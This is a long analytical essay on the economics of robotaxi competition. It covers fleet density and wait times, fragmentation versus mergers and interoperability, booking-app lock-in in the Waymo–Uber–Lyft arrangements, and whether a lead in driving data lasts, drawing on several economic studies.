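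It is also unclear how strongly waits respond to the number of idle cars. Controlling for traffic speed and district, Rosaia estimates that a 1% increase in the density of idle drivers cuts the wait by 0.67%. Doubling the density would then cut the wait by 37%, compared with 29% under the square-root rule. (Rosaia writes that doubling cuts the wait in half, but that doesn't follow from the estimate.) The direct comparison between the apps suggests a weaker effect. Based on the number of idle drivers, the smaller app's riders should have waited 31% longer under the square-root rule and 43% longer under Rosaia's estimate, but they waited 9% longer. If part of every wait doesn't depend on distance, a large fleet's advantage is smaller than the formula implies.

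### What would happen if the fleets merged

If splitting cars between two apps is wasteful, merging the apps should help, but the merged company could also raise fares. Rosaia built a model of New York to compare the two effects.

In the model, each app sets a fare and a driver payment for every pair of districts and every hour of the week. Riders choose one of the apps or another way to travel, based on fares and waits. Drivers decide when to work, where to wait and which app to use. Each trip moves the driver, so a morning rush into Midtown strands drivers there, as it does in reality. Rosaia then changed the structure of the market and let fares, waits and drivers' choices adjust.

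A driver who kept both apps open was available to riders on either one. But only about half of the city's drivers completed trips for both companies in July 2019, and drivers were available on both apps at once for less than 5% of their idle time. A rider on one app could therefore miss a free car nearby that was waiting on the other.

The final version of the study appeared in *Econometrica* in 2025, with slightly different results from the 2024 draft. In it, Rosaia finds that the apps' power over prices and the splitting of riders and drivers between them cost New York $176 million a year and wasted 21% of the traffic that drivers generated. In the draft, the splitting accounted for about 70% of the financial loss. The final version compares two remedies:

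- **A merger** would cut traffic by 8%, but the merged company would raise fares by 4%, leaving riders $77 million a year worse off.
- **Interoperability**, which lets an idle car on either app answer a request made on the other, would cut wasteful traffic by 6% and leave riders $63 million a year better off.

Most of the efficiency gain comes from pooling the cars, which doesn't require a single owner, so a large robotaxi fleet's density advantage isn't by itself a reason to want a monopoly. The two apps carried over 15 million trips a month, so each change is worth well under a dollar per trip to riders.

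The draft found that a merger improved efficiency most in sparse outer districts, where the nearest driver was often far away. In southern Manhattan, waits were already close to their minimum, so pooling drivers helped less and fares rose more. The draft also found that the apps charged less than the profit-maximising fares, perhaps to attract customers or avoid trouble with regulators. If they had maximised profits, a merger would have reduced total welfare by as much as $295 million a year instead of raising it. A robotaxi monopolist might keep fares low at first for similar reasons, but it might raise them later.

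### Empty trips between neighbourhoods

Two separate fleets can also waste miles moving cars back to where riders want them. Suppose 100 people travel from the centre to the airport in an hour and 100 travel the other way. A single fleet needs no empty trips between the two. But if one company gets 60 of the outbound riders and 40 of the inbound ones, it has to send 20 empty cars back to the centre, and its rival has to send 20 empty cars to the airport.

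*The Price of Fragmentation in Mobility-on-Demand Services* (Séjourné, Samaranayake and Banerjee, 2017) examines how this cost changes as a market grows. If each rider in the example picks a company by tossing a coin, the imbalances cause about 11 empty trips for every 200 rides. With 100 times as many riders, they cause about 113 for every 20,000, because random differences grow only with the square root of demand. The extra cost per ride therefore falls by 90%. The paper also shows that in some networks even the total extra cost shrinks towards zero as demand grows.

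This result depends on each company having the same share of riders everywhere. If one is popular downtown and the other near the airport, the imbalances don't even out as the market grows, and the extra cost per ride persists. In simulations with New York taxi data, uneven shares made the total extra cost 10 to 100 times higher in a large market. The model ignores prices and the companies' reactions to each other, but the finding matters for robotaxis because their operators choose different service areas. Two operators, one strong in the centre and the other in the suburbs, could waste more miles than two that both serve every district.

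### Which districts a small fleet gives up

A small fleet can shorten its pickup times by serving only part of the city instead of all of it, as most robotaxi operators do when they start. In early September 2026, Waymo had about 100 cars in Dallas and served roughly 50 square miles. If half of the cars were idle, there would be one idle car per square mile, enough for two-minute pickups at 15 miles an hour. If the same fleet were spread over 200 square miles, pickups would take four minutes.

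An operator that withdraws to a smaller area loses possible trips, because it can serve a trip only if both ends lie inside that area. If the area contains half of all starting points and half of all destinations, and the two are unrelated, the operator can serve only a quarter of the trips. Real journeys are often short, so the actual loss is smaller, but a rival that serves the whole city can still offer many trips that the small operator can't.

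Ghili and Kumar (2020), in *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness*, found that small ride-hailing companies withdrew from parts of New York even without a formal boundary. Nobody can observe the rides people would have taken if a car had been available, so Ghili and Kumar compared the number of rides leaving a district with the number entering it. People who travel somewhere usually travel back. If many riders take Lyft to Staten Island but few take it home, while Uber's rides balance, Lyft probably has too few cars there.

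They applied this test to Uber, Lyft and a smaller company, Via. For all three, outgoing rides were lowest relative to incoming ones in the less densely populated boroughs, and the ratio fell more steeply for the smaller companies. The proposed explanation is that drivers want to avoid both long idle spells and long drives to pickups. Drivers spread out to avoid idle spells, because each additional driver in a district takes requests from the others. But they also gather where there are already many drivers and requests, because pickups are shorter there. Pickups are long everywhere on a small app, so its drivers are drawn more strongly to busy districts.

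Ghili and Kumar estimated that in New York, size stops affecting a company's coverage once it provides about 3.5 million rides a month. Two versions of the calculation gave 3.29 million and 3.65 million. Lyft reached roughly this size in mid-2018, according to a revision of the study (Ghili and Kumar, 2021). Uber was well above it, and Via was well below. For comparison, Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in all of California in September 2026.

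A company below this threshold can still make money by concentrating on busy districts. The threshold is specific to New York and may not be very robust. *Management Science* later accepted what appears to be the same study under a new title, *Spatial Distribution of Access to Service*. The new abstract still reports that small companies neglect sparse districts more than large ones do, but it no longer mentions a minimum size.

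A robotaxi operator can order its cars into a suburb, which Uber and Lyft can't do with their drivers. That should reduce the neglect of sparse areas but not eliminate it. The 2021 revision shows that even a company with full control over where its cars wait would favour dense districts, because long pickups waste its cars' time too. Such a company would favour them less than drivers do, because a driver who leaves a suburb ignores the longer pickups this causes for the drivers who stay.

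Chen and Geroliminis model this kind of central control. Two companies each divide a fleet between a busy city centre and a less busy region, and fares don't change. The smaller company puts all its cars in one region until its share of the total reaches 7.6% when the companies have 500 cars between them, 13.7% when they have 300, and 22.9% when they have 200. Those shares come to 38, 41 and 46 cars, so the smaller company's decision seems to depend much more on how many cars it has than on its market share.

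In the 500-car case, the small company chooses the region outside the centre, where it faces less competition from the leader's cars. Ghili and Kumar's model has only one company, so it leaves out this reason to avoid the centre. A small robotaxi fleet could reasonably concentrate on the centre or on the area outside it. It will probably not cover the whole city well, so riders who want one app for every trip have a reason to prefer the leader.

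### How many fleets can one city support?

The table uses the earlier formula to give rough estimates of the cost per ride of idling, pickups and waiting when one, two or five equal fleets share all the rides in 100 square miles. It again assumes a speed of 15 miles an hour and values an hour of a car's time at $20 and an hour of a rider's at $40. It excludes the cost of depots, local staff and the ride itself.

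| Total rides per hour | One fleet | Two fleets | Five fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $6.46 | $8.14 | $11.05 |
| 2,000 | $3.00 | $3.78 | $5.13 |
| 20,000 | $1.39 | $1.75 | $2.38 |

The bottom row is about as dense as the part of New York that Rosaia studied, where the two apps together served roughly 210 rides an hour per square mile. At that density, having five fleets instead of one would add about $1 to the cost of each ride, or 5% of a $19.40 fare. Lower prices from competition could outweigh that increase. In the top row, which is closer to a quiet suburb, having two fleets instead of one adds $1.68 per ride, and having five adds $4.59.

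Assuming equal fleets favors the newcomer. With a tenth of the rides, a newcomer would have a disadvantage of about $1.60 a ride in the dense market and more than $7 in the sparse one. A well-funded company might absorb the disadvantage in the dense market for a few years while it grew, but the one in the sparse market would be very hard to overcome without a much cheaper car.

Based on density alone, a city like New York or central San Francisco therefore seems to have room for several fleets, and a typical suburb for one or perhaps two. These are my rough judgements from a simple formula, and other studies support the general pattern more than the exact numbers.

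Lyft was far smaller than Uber when its co-founder John Zimmer told reporters that its average wait had fallen to three minutes, about the same as Uber's (Taipei Times, 2016). Zimmer had an interest in saying so, but Rosaia's data show a similarly small gap three years later, and the two companies continued to share the American market. *Sharing economy in the era of full automation*, a 2026 simulation, illustrates why adding cars eventually stops helping. Once a platform had enough driverless cars to serve nearly every request, adding more mainly increased the hours they spent empty.

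Shapiro (2017), in *Density of Demand and the Benefit of Uber*, found the same contrast between dense and sparse districts when comparing Uber with New York's street-hailed taxis. Uber's arrival was worth about $0.10 a ride to its customers in the densest parts of the city, where an empty taxi was usually passing anyway, and over $1.00 in the least dense parts. Shapiro compared two ways of finding a car, so the figures don't measure the effect of fleet size, but they suggest that better matching is worth little where cars are already plentiful.

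In theory, competition can also make riders worse off if the market is too thin. Turan and Alizadeh (2020) cite earlier work on ride-hailing with this result in *Competition in Electric Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems*. They model two driverless fleets with identical costs and prove that, under a mild condition, competition never raises fares above a monopolist's. But their model has no pickup distances, so it leaves out the main advantage of a large fleet.

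Robotaxi rides are still fairly sparse. Waymo's California rides averaged about 2,100 an hour in September 2026, across an area much larger than 100 square miles. A rival's disadvantage should shrink as the market grows. Under the cost formula, its disadvantage per ride halves if total rides increase eightfold and it keeps the same share. A second operator's lower density is therefore a bigger obstacle now than it would be if robotaxis became as common as Ubers, although the operator still has to survive until then.

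Because density is local, a challenger can also catch up in a few places by putting most of its fleet there. Waymo and Tesla, for example, have about equal mileage in Austin. If they serve similar areas of the city, Waymo's national lead doesn't shorten its riders' waits there. Density is less strictly local in neighbouring cities such as Dallas and Fort Worth, which can share some cars and trips.

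## With no drivers to recruit, can an operator or a booking app lock riders in?

Neither operators nor booking apps have a strong hold on riders so far. People can keep several apps on a phone and take the cheaper or closer car, and Waymo built a share of about 15% in San Francisco and Los Angeles without any bookings from Uber. Contracts limit riders' choices more than habit does. In Austin and Atlanta, riders can book a Waymo only through Uber until January 2028. After that, the booking app's strength in each city will probably depend on how many developers have good driverless cars there.

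### What happens to the ride-hailing loop

Uber and Lyft are two-sided markets, where riders come for nearby cars and drivers come for frequent requests. When more riders join, drivers spend less time idle and earn more per hour, so more drivers work. The extra drivers shorten waits, which attracts more riders. The loop can also reverse. If riders leave, drivers earn less and switch to the other app, and the remaining riders wait longer. A new app starts with neither group, so it usually has to pay drivers to wait and give riders discounts until the loop starts.

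A robotaxi operator buys cars instead of recruiting drivers for its side of this loop. If it has the money and the permits, it can put 200 cars on the street on its first day, even if no one has downloaded its app. The leader can't stop it by signing up the best drivers or paying them to stay loyal.

The drawback is that the operator pays for its cars even when they are idle. Suppose, as before, that a robotaxi costs the operator $20 an hour. Running 200 cars for 16 hours a day then costs about $23 million a year. If fares cover only a third of that, the operator loses more than $15 million a year in one city. A ride-hailing app with too few riders would lose much less, because its drivers would bear most of the cost of waiting, or go home.

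An established app can also add cars without buying any. Tunay Tunca, a management professor at the University of Maryland, says in WTOP's *How much do Uber and Lyft drivers need to fear robotaxis* (2026) that Uber only has to take a smaller commission to get more drivers on the road.

Uber and Lyft may already be doing this. Gridwise's *Autonomous vehicle impact on traditional rideshare report* uses drivers' own records up to the second quarter of 2026. It found that platform fees in San Francisco fell by 47% while riders paid the same and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. The timing fits a response to Waymo, but fees can fall for other reasons, such as cheaper insurance. The figures also don't show the loop reversing in San Francisco, which would normally appear first as lower earnings for drivers.

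Part of the loop remains without drivers, because more riders still justify more cars and more cars still shorten waits. But the company now pays for the cars itself, so a rich entrant can add them before it has the riders. The industry as a whole may also gain from a second large fleet. In a numerical example with fixed fares, Chen and Geroliminis found that two fleets of similar size served more riders and made more profit in total than one large fleet and one very small one. An entrant that can afford to grow quickly therefore spends less time at the very small size, which works worst.

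### How freely riders switch

An app locks riders in when switching to another is difficult or means giving something up. Installing a second app and entering a card number takes only a few minutes. Memberships such as Uber One discourage switching slightly, because subscribers lose their discounts when they ride with someone else. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) models two rival fleets and leaves out loyalty. Every rider in the model takes the closer car, whichever company sends it, so a company has no advantage with riders it has carried before.

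Real riders also care about the fare and the car. The best evidence comes from Obi, whose app compares prices across ride services. Its first study, in spring 2025, found that a Waymo ride cost 31% more than an Uber and 41% more than a Lyft, and that Waymo had the longest waits. Still, 70% of those who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, according to In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo's Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*.

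The price gap then shrank. Obi's second study covered nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026. Sherwood News' *Tesla's robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* reports that by then the premium had almost disappeared on longer trips, partly because Waymo had cut its prices and partly because Uber and Lyft had raised theirs. The 2025 figures therefore no longer show what riders pay.

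Tesla charged an average of $1.99 per kilometre, less than half what its rivals charged, according to Obi (2026). But its cars were scarce and still carried a safety driver.

| Service | Average wait, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Uber | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | 5.1 minutes |
| Waymo | 5.7 minutes |
| Tesla | 15.3 minutes |

Tesla had about 156 cars in the area and Waymo had roughly 1,000, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). If the same fraction of each fleet was idle, the square-root rule predicts that Tesla's waits would be 2.5 times as long as Waymo's. The actual waits were 2.7 times as long. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the two companies covered different areas and Tesla's low fares probably kept its cars busier.

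If riders valued waiting time at $40 an hour, as New Yorkers did, waiting 12 minutes longer for a Tesla than for an Uber cost them about $8. Tesla charged at least $1.99 less per kilometre, so it was the better deal on rides longer than about four kilometres. An entrant with a sixth of the leader's cars could therefore still attract riders, but only at a fare that may not have covered its costs. Ashwini Anburajan, Obi's chief executive, doubted that Tesla could remain competitive with such long waits.

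Waymo's average wait rose from 4.3 minutes in April 2025 to 5.7 minutes, even though its waits outside peak hours fell and were often similar to Uber's and Lyft's. Unless the mix of places in the two samples explains the difference, waits at peak hours must have grown a good deal. We would expect this of a fleet with a fixed number of cars, because Waymo can't add cars at peak hours the way Uber can attract more drivers by raising their pay.

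Riders who pay more and wait longer for a Waymo may prefer driverless cars in general rather than Waymo in particular. In its 2025 survey, Obi asked people to compare Waymo with services that had human drivers, so the results don't separate the two preferences. Riders who want a driverless car could also get one from Tesla or Zoox, and no published survey yet shows how many Waymo customers would switch to a cheaper one.

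Limited service areas also force riders to use more than one app. Someone in Dallas whose office is outside Waymo's 50-square-mile service area still needs Uber, however much they like Waymo. This protects both the booking apps and new entrants for now, because people who already compare two apps are more likely to try a third. If one operator covered whole cities with short waits, many of its riders would probably stop checking the alternatives.

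### Cars can also use several apps

A driver who works for two apps has to watch both and log out of one when the other sends a passenger. A fleet operator can automate this with software that offers the same idle car on three apps and withdraws it from the other two once someone books it.

*Competitive ride-sourcing market with a third-party integrator* (2020) describes a version of this that already existed for cars with human drivers. A rider sends one request through an app that lists several companies, and any idle car from those companies can take it. Rosaia estimates that this kind of interoperability would have left New York's riders better off.

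If every fleet took bookings from every app, no app could keep riders by offering exclusive cars, and a fleet owner wouldn't need many riders of its own. Whether this happens depends much more on contracts than on technology.

### Three models of apps competing with robotaxis

Economists have modelled competition between hired drivers and purchased cars in several ways. Three of these models are especially useful here because a different assumption matters most in each.

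#### Can a platform beat a cheaper robotaxi firm?

Noh, Tunca and Xu's *Evolution of Ride Services* is the study behind the University of Maryland finding that platforms usually have an edge over companies that own their cars. In the model, the two compete for riders who care about fares and waiting times. In larger markets, the platform often has more riders, more profit, shorter waits and higher fares, even when its rides cost more to provide.

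Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) gives two reasons for the platform's advantage. A platform can change its supply quickly by changing its commission. It also has little money tied up in cars, so low fares reduce its income without causing huge losses, whereas a robotaxi firm has already spent the money on its fleet and can't easily get it back. Tunca cites Cruise, where General Motors spent heavily on research and cars before pulling out.

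Competition doesn't always help riders in this model. The robotaxi firm sets low fares to attract customers, and the platform has to respond. Low fares bring in people who would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, so waits get longer. Total supply can fall after the robotaxi firm arrives, because drivers leave faster than it adds cars. If riders are impatient and the new firm's costs are high, society as a whole can be worse off.

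In the Bay Area in late 2025, Uber had shorter waits than Waymo and a much larger share of the market, as the model predicts. But the model also predicts higher prices on the platform, and Waymo was more expensive than Uber. The most likely reason is that riders were willing to pay extra for a driverless car, which would give Waymo an advantage unrelated to costs.

The result also holds only while robotaxis lack a very large cost advantage, as they still did in mid-2026.

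#### When do driverless cars make everyone poorer?

Auyon Siddiq and Terry Taylor ask a different question: are two competing platforms better off once they can get driverless cars? In an early version of the study, Siddiq and Taylor, in *Ride-hailing Platforms*, use two simple equations for each company:

rides requested = a − b × own fare + c × rival's fare

drivers available = k × own pay − g × rival's pay

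The letters stand for positive numbers that describe the market. A large c means riders switch easily between the companies, and a large g means drivers do. A company first decides how many driverless cars to buy. Then both companies set fares and pay, and each hires drivers for any rides its cars can't cover. The model leaves out waiting times, so it includes no density advantage.

The order of these decisions produces the main result. Suppose a driver costs $12 a ride, while a robotaxi that the company already owns costs $3 a ride in energy and cleaning. A $10 fare loses $2 with a driver but brings in $7 with an idle robotaxi. So once a company has the cars, it has a reason to cut fares to fill them. Its rival cuts fares in response, and fares can fall by more than the companies save on drivers.

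In the published version of *Ride-Hailing Platforms*, when platforms own the driverless cars, access to them reduces the platforms' profits if and only if the cars are expensive. Expensive cars also leave riders and drivers worse off as a group, because riders save less in fares than drivers lose in pay. If private individuals own the cars, access reduces platforms' profits if and only if the cars are cheap. Siddiq told UCLA Anderson Review, in *Robotaxis Aren't Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits*, that partnerships between platforms and developers resemble platform ownership, because the partners decide how many cars to deploy before they know how many people will want rides.

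At today's costs, the American firms are probably on the wrong side of this line, since every robotaxi service was still losing money in late 2025. But the price war hadn't started by then. Uber and Lyft were raising their fares in the Bay Area while Waymo cut its own. A company has little reason to cut fares sharply when it can already fill its cars, so the model should apply better once fleets have spare capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides, which may be an early sign of spare capacity.

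The early version also shows that a platform can benefit when its rival gets driverless cars. The rival competes harder for riders but hires fewer drivers, which makes drivers cheaper for the platform that still needs them. Whether that platform gains overall depends on how sensitive drivers are to pay and riders are to fares. Uber doesn't get this benefit from Waymo or Tesla, because neither was competing for its drivers. It would get some if Lyft switched to driverless cars.

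#### Does it matter whether robotaxis and drivers share an app?

The third model combines a fixed fleet of robotaxis with human drivers who come and go. Lian and van Ryzin (2025), in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*, assume that demand varies from hour to hour and that pickups take less time when there are more idle cars in an area. They compare four markets, which differ in whether robotaxis and drivers share one dispatch system and whether the robotaxis belong to a single firm or to many competing firms.

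The table shows one of Lian and van Ryzin's numerical examples, based on New York's demand in June 2019. The figures come from their online appendix, with hourly prices converted into the fare for a 25-minute ride. Without robotaxis, the city in the example has an average of about 13,200 drivers at work.

| Robotaxi supply | Dispatch | Fare | Robotaxis | Drivers at work | Riders' gain or loss per hour |
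|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Shared | $7.90 | 11,822 | 2,715 | $91,000 gain |
| One firm | Separate | $11.57 | 16,488 | 553 | $97,000 loss |
| Many firms | Shared | $4.94 | 13,922 | 1,500 | $216,000 gain |
| Many firms | Separate | $4.96 | 14,698 | 1,194 | $209,000 gain |

Riders end up worse off than they were with human drivers alone under only one arrangement, in which a single robotaxi firm runs its own dispatch system. The firm buys nearly 40% more cars than it would on a shared system. Its large fleet takes so many trips that the remaining human drivers spend too long idle, and most of them quit. With few drivers left to compete against, the firm can raise its fares.

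Competition among robotaxi firms affects fares much more than the shared app does. Separating the two systems adds 2 cents to the fare when there are many firms and $3.67 when there is only one.

The monopolist also has a strong reason to stay off the shared system. In this example, it makes a profit of about $114,000 an hour on a separate system and $48,000 on a shared one. In a second example, where drivers' pay has to rise faster to attract more of them, it makes $121,000 on a separate system and $68,000 on a shared one. Riders in the second example gain from robotaxis in all four markets, because human-driven rides were expensive to begin with.

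These fares are far too low to be forecasts. Nobody sells 25-minute rides for $5 in New York, and the model's robotaxi costs cover little beyond the car, its energy and its maintenance. Including the costs of depots, remote assistance and engineers would raise all four fares. The separate system also puts every robotaxi on one network, so the last row leaves out the effect of dividing the cars among Waymo's, Tesla's and Zoox's apps. A city with several closed apps would do worse than the last row shows, particularly where rides are sparse.

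But the model assumes a robotaxi costs $180,000 and lasts three years. Baidu says it can build one for less than $30,000.

### The price of a car for the rush hour

Whether human drivers remain useful depends largely on what a robotaxi costs. In Lian and van Ryzin's data, demand ranged from 4,720 to 51,166 requests an hour. A company that bought enough robotaxis for the busiest hour would have most of them idle in the quietest.

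A $180,000 car costs $164 a day over three years. If the company needs it for only four busy hours a day, that is $41 per hour of use, so a driver who will work the rush for $25 an hour is cheaper. At $30,000, the same car costs $27 a day, or less than $7 per busy hour.

The appendix gives a general rule for a market with two levels of demand, a shared dispatch system and a single robotaxi firm. The firm buys enough cars for the peak if

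share of hours at the peak ≥ c / (w − v)

Here c is the hourly cost of owning a car, w is the hourly pay needed to attract a driver, and v is the hourly cost of running a car. An extra robotaxi costs c every hour and saves w − v in each hour when it replaces a driver. In the appendix's example, c/(w − v) is 57%, so drivers still serve the peaks unless busy hours make up more than 57% of all hours. If cars cost a sixth as much and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall to 9.5%, and the firm would buy enough robotaxis to cover any peak lasting more than about two and a quarter hours a day.

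Baidu's figure covers only manufacturing, and an operator also has to park, charge and clean each extra car, so the true ratio is higher. Still, the argument that robotaxis will always need human drivers at busy times depends on cars being expensive. Even with cheap cars, human drivers may still be needed for rare events such as concerts, snowstorms and New Year's Eve.

### Five routes to the rider

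The arrangements between operators and booking apps changed a good deal during 2026.

Riders now usually book Waymo's cars through its own app. Riders in Phoenix could also book through Uber until a three-year pilot ended in the spring. Popa (2026) reported the change on 29 June in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*, and the Financial Times dated it to May.

In November 2026, Uber was still the only app for booking a Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*. Waymo told Uber in July that it would open its own app in both cities in January 2028. IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, adds that the contract allows this from then and that Waymo will keep serving Uber's riders until the agreement ends in May 2028.

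The exclusivity binds Uber as well as Waymo. An Uber spokesperson said that ending it would also free Uber to add other driverless cars in the two cities (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). Until then, a small developer that wants to start in Austin can't use the city's largest booking app, so the contract protects Waymo from some rivals.

**Waymo with Lyft.** Waymo and Lyft announced a looser arrangement for Nashville in September 2025. Riders would book through Waymo's app at first, and later through Lyft's as well. Lyft's fleet subsidiary, Flexdrive, would charge, clean and maintain the cars. Waymo can therefore use Lyft's depots while riders continue to book with it directly.

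Tesla takes bookings only through its own app. It keeps the whole fare and all its rider data, but it has to find enough riders for every car by itself.

Uber has many robotaxi suppliers, which offer different mixes of cars, software and fleet services. Zoox, the best known of the newer ones, sells rides in Las Vegas on both its own app and Uber's. Uber is testing a robotaxi service with the carmaker Lucid. Washenko (2026) suggested in *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix* that Uber might come to rely more on its own robotaxis than on outside partners.

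| Route | Apps that can take the booking | Who looks after the rider |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix | Waymo | Waymo |
| Waymo in Austin and Atlanta | Uber until January 2028, then both until May 2028 | Uber, then shared |
| Waymo in Nashville | Waymo, with Lyft to follow | Mainly Waymo |
| Tesla | Tesla | Tesla |
| Zoox in Las Vegas | Zoox and Uber | Whichever app the rider used |

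The relationship between Waymo and Uber had soured before July. According to the Financial Times' sources, Waymo was unhappy with how Uber routed and cleaned Waymo's cars, and Uber complained about limits on how it could deploy them. A group of Waymo cars reportedly got lost in Atlanta in May because of Uber's routing. Uber had written to Waymo about cars illegally passing school buses. Dividing the service between two companies makes it easier for each to blame the other, and a rider with a dirty or late car may not know which one to complain to.

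### Which part becomes replaceable?

The title of Asplund's analysis for the research firm Sacra, *Booking.com of robotaxi*, describes what Uber hopes to become. Travellers book hotels through Booking.com because it lists nearly all of them, and most hotels can't afford to leave. If any fleet can eventually buy good driving software, fleet operators might need Uber in the same way.

Uber can offer a developer two things that would be expensive to build. It already has riders in the city, so a new fleet can fill its cars in the first week. It can also send a human driver when a trip leaves the service area or every robotaxi is busy, so riders don't need to check a second app. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Of Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits* (2026) calls such combinations of human drivers and robotaxis hybrid networks and asks whether they are a short transition or a lasting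 arrangement.

A shared network is especially useful in thin markets. Lian and van Ryzin give an example with 500 potential requests an hour, where drivers can't earn a living without robotaxis on the network. When five or ten robotaxis join the same dispatch system, pickups become quick enough for some drivers to make a living. A small city might therefore support one app that combines drivers and robotaxis, even if it couldn't support a separate service for each.

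Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called booking through Uber "a little bit of a crapshoot", because a rider who wants a Waymo may get an ordinary car. She said Waymo needed a direct relationship with its riders. Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) quotes her Bloomberg interview and Bloomberg's figure of more than 500,000 Waymo trips a week. At that volume, a company can fill its cars in its main cities without much help from other booking apps.

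Mawakana also said that Waymo used partners early on because it lacked scale. This makes economic sense, because a small fleet gains a lot from another company's riders, while a large one mostly gives up part of its fare. We should therefore expect successful operators to leave the booking apps city by city as they grow, and new ones to replace them. In 2026, Waymo left Uber's app in Phoenix and Zoox joined the app in Las Vegas.

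Huang (2026), in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*, describes the dispute between Waymo and Uber as one about control of the app. Uber's shares fell by more than 4% on the day news of Waymo's plan came out, although the change involved only two cities and was 17 months away. A one-day fall is only rough evidence, but it suggests that shareholders didn't see Waymo as one of thirty interchangeable suppliers.

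The disagreement is mainly about how many comparable driverless services a city will have. If Waymo is the only good one, riders who want a driverless car will download its app, and Lian and van Ryzin's example shows how much Waymo could gain by keeping them there. If Tesla, Zoox and two other companies offer similar rides, most people will care about the fare and the wait, and an app that compares all of them becomes more useful. Uber's position would still be weak if the best operators refused to list their cars on its app, as Tesla does, because the app would be less convenient without them.

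Uber and Waymo are also trying to influence the outcome through legislation. The Financial Times reported that Uber proposed a rule in New Jersey requiring human drivers to provide at least 85% of the trips on any platform offering robotaxis during a three-year pilot. Tesla and Waymo couldn't meet that requirement with their own apps, because they have no human drivers. Waymo supported high licence fees for new operators, which it could pay more easily than the small developers Uber wants to recruit.

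Austin and Atlanta should provide better evidence in early 2028, when riders will be able to book the same Waymo cars through Waymo's app or Uber's for about four months. If most riders move to Waymo's app even though Uber also offers human drivers, the booking app's hold on riders is weak. If they stay with Uber, Waymo will have to decide in May whether dealing with riders directly is worth losing some of them. Uber will be free to add other driverless cars in January, which will complicate the comparison but also show whether riders who ask for a robotaxi care which company built it.

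## Does a lead in driving software and data last?

A lead in driving software seems to last for years, but not indefinitely. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020. Baidu followed in about two years, and Tesla and Zoox within about six. More driving data improves the software, but each gain takes far more data than the last. Better training methods also reduce the amount of data a follower needs. A follower can't buy the leader's safety record, but a single software fault can affect the leader's whole fleet at once and damage that record.

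### From more miles to better driving

The case for a lasting lead rests on a loop:

1. A larger fleet drives more miles, so it meets more rare events, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light.
2. Engineers use recordings of these events to retrain and test the software.
3. The improved software can handle more streets and worse weather, with less help from people.
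4. The operator can then run more cars in more places, and they drive more miles.

Suppose an event happens once per million miles, and engineers need 20 examples of it. Waymo's driverless fleet would collect them in about five weeks at its average pace from the second quarter of 2026. Tesla's would take about 36 weeks, even at its best weekly pace.

Evans described two versions of this loop in 2017. In the first, cars can check the maps they follow, so a company with 500,000 cars on the road would have fresher maps than one with 10,000, and its cars would meet fewer surprises. In the second, recordings of real traffic help the software predict what people will do next and make simulators more realistic. Waymo was already practising mostly in simulation. It drove about 25,000 autonomous miles a week on real roads, but it had simulated a billion miles in 2016, or about 19 million a week.

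Beyond a modest fleet size, more driving probably gives an operator little further advantage in maps. In a territory with 2,000 miles of road, a fleet that drives 400,000 miles a week, roughly what Waymo and Tesla each drove in Austin, passes an average point every 50 minutes. A fleet a tenth as large passes it about every eight hours, which is often enough to notice most roadworks on the day they start. Both fleets would pass quiet streets less often. Small companies could also pool their maps, as Evans pointed out, or buy updates from delivery firms. He asked whether good maps were a barrier to entry or just a condition of it, and this arithmetic suggests that they are a condition.

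Evans left the question about driving data open. A search engine can keep improving almost forever because its answers can always be more relevant, but driving seems to have a ceiling. If a car can drive in Naples for a year without getting confused, he wrote, there isn't much left to improve. The number of lasting competitors depends on how much data it takes to get close to that ceiling and how many companies can collect that much.

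### When data protects a leader

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two companies that improve their products by learning from customers. The value of each company's product to a customer is:

value = s + f(N)

Here s is the value before any learning, and f(N) is the value the company has added by serving customers for N periods. The function f stops rising once the company has learned all it can. In each period, customers choose whichever company offers the better combination of value and price. Only the winner learns from serving them, so a company that wins once becomes harder to beat.

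An entrant can still overtake the leader if it has more left to learn. Suppose the two have equal costs. Riders value a ride with the leader at $20, and the leader has nothing more to learn. They value a ride with the entrant at $17 today, but would value it at $21 after the entrant had carried passengers for a year. The leader can cut its fare to cost, so the entrant has to charge $3 less than cost to win riders this year. From next year, it can charge $1 more than cost and keep them. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the profits from all later years are worth $9 per ride today, which is more than the $3 the entrant loses this year. The leader can't profitably stop it.

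Suppose the entrant's rides could match the leader's but never surpass them. Competition between two equal services would push fares down to cost, so the entrant would never earn back its $3 and would have no reason to spend it. The leader would keep the market even though a rival could have caught up within a year. This is the best theoretical reason to think a temporary lead in software could last.

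But the model assumes that one company can serve every customer, which a robotaxi leader with too few cars can't do. An entrant can then fill its own cars without undercutting the leader by $3, and it still learns from those rides. The protection should therefore be weaker until the leader has enough cars to carry everyone who wants a ride.

Riders also lose nothing by switching. When a Waymo learns to handle an unusual junction, the improvement helps every passenger, not just the one who was aboard. Hagiu and Wright contrast this with a thermostat that learns one household's habits, which makes that household reluctant to change brands. In *Data-enabled learning*, a later article on policy, they conclude that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

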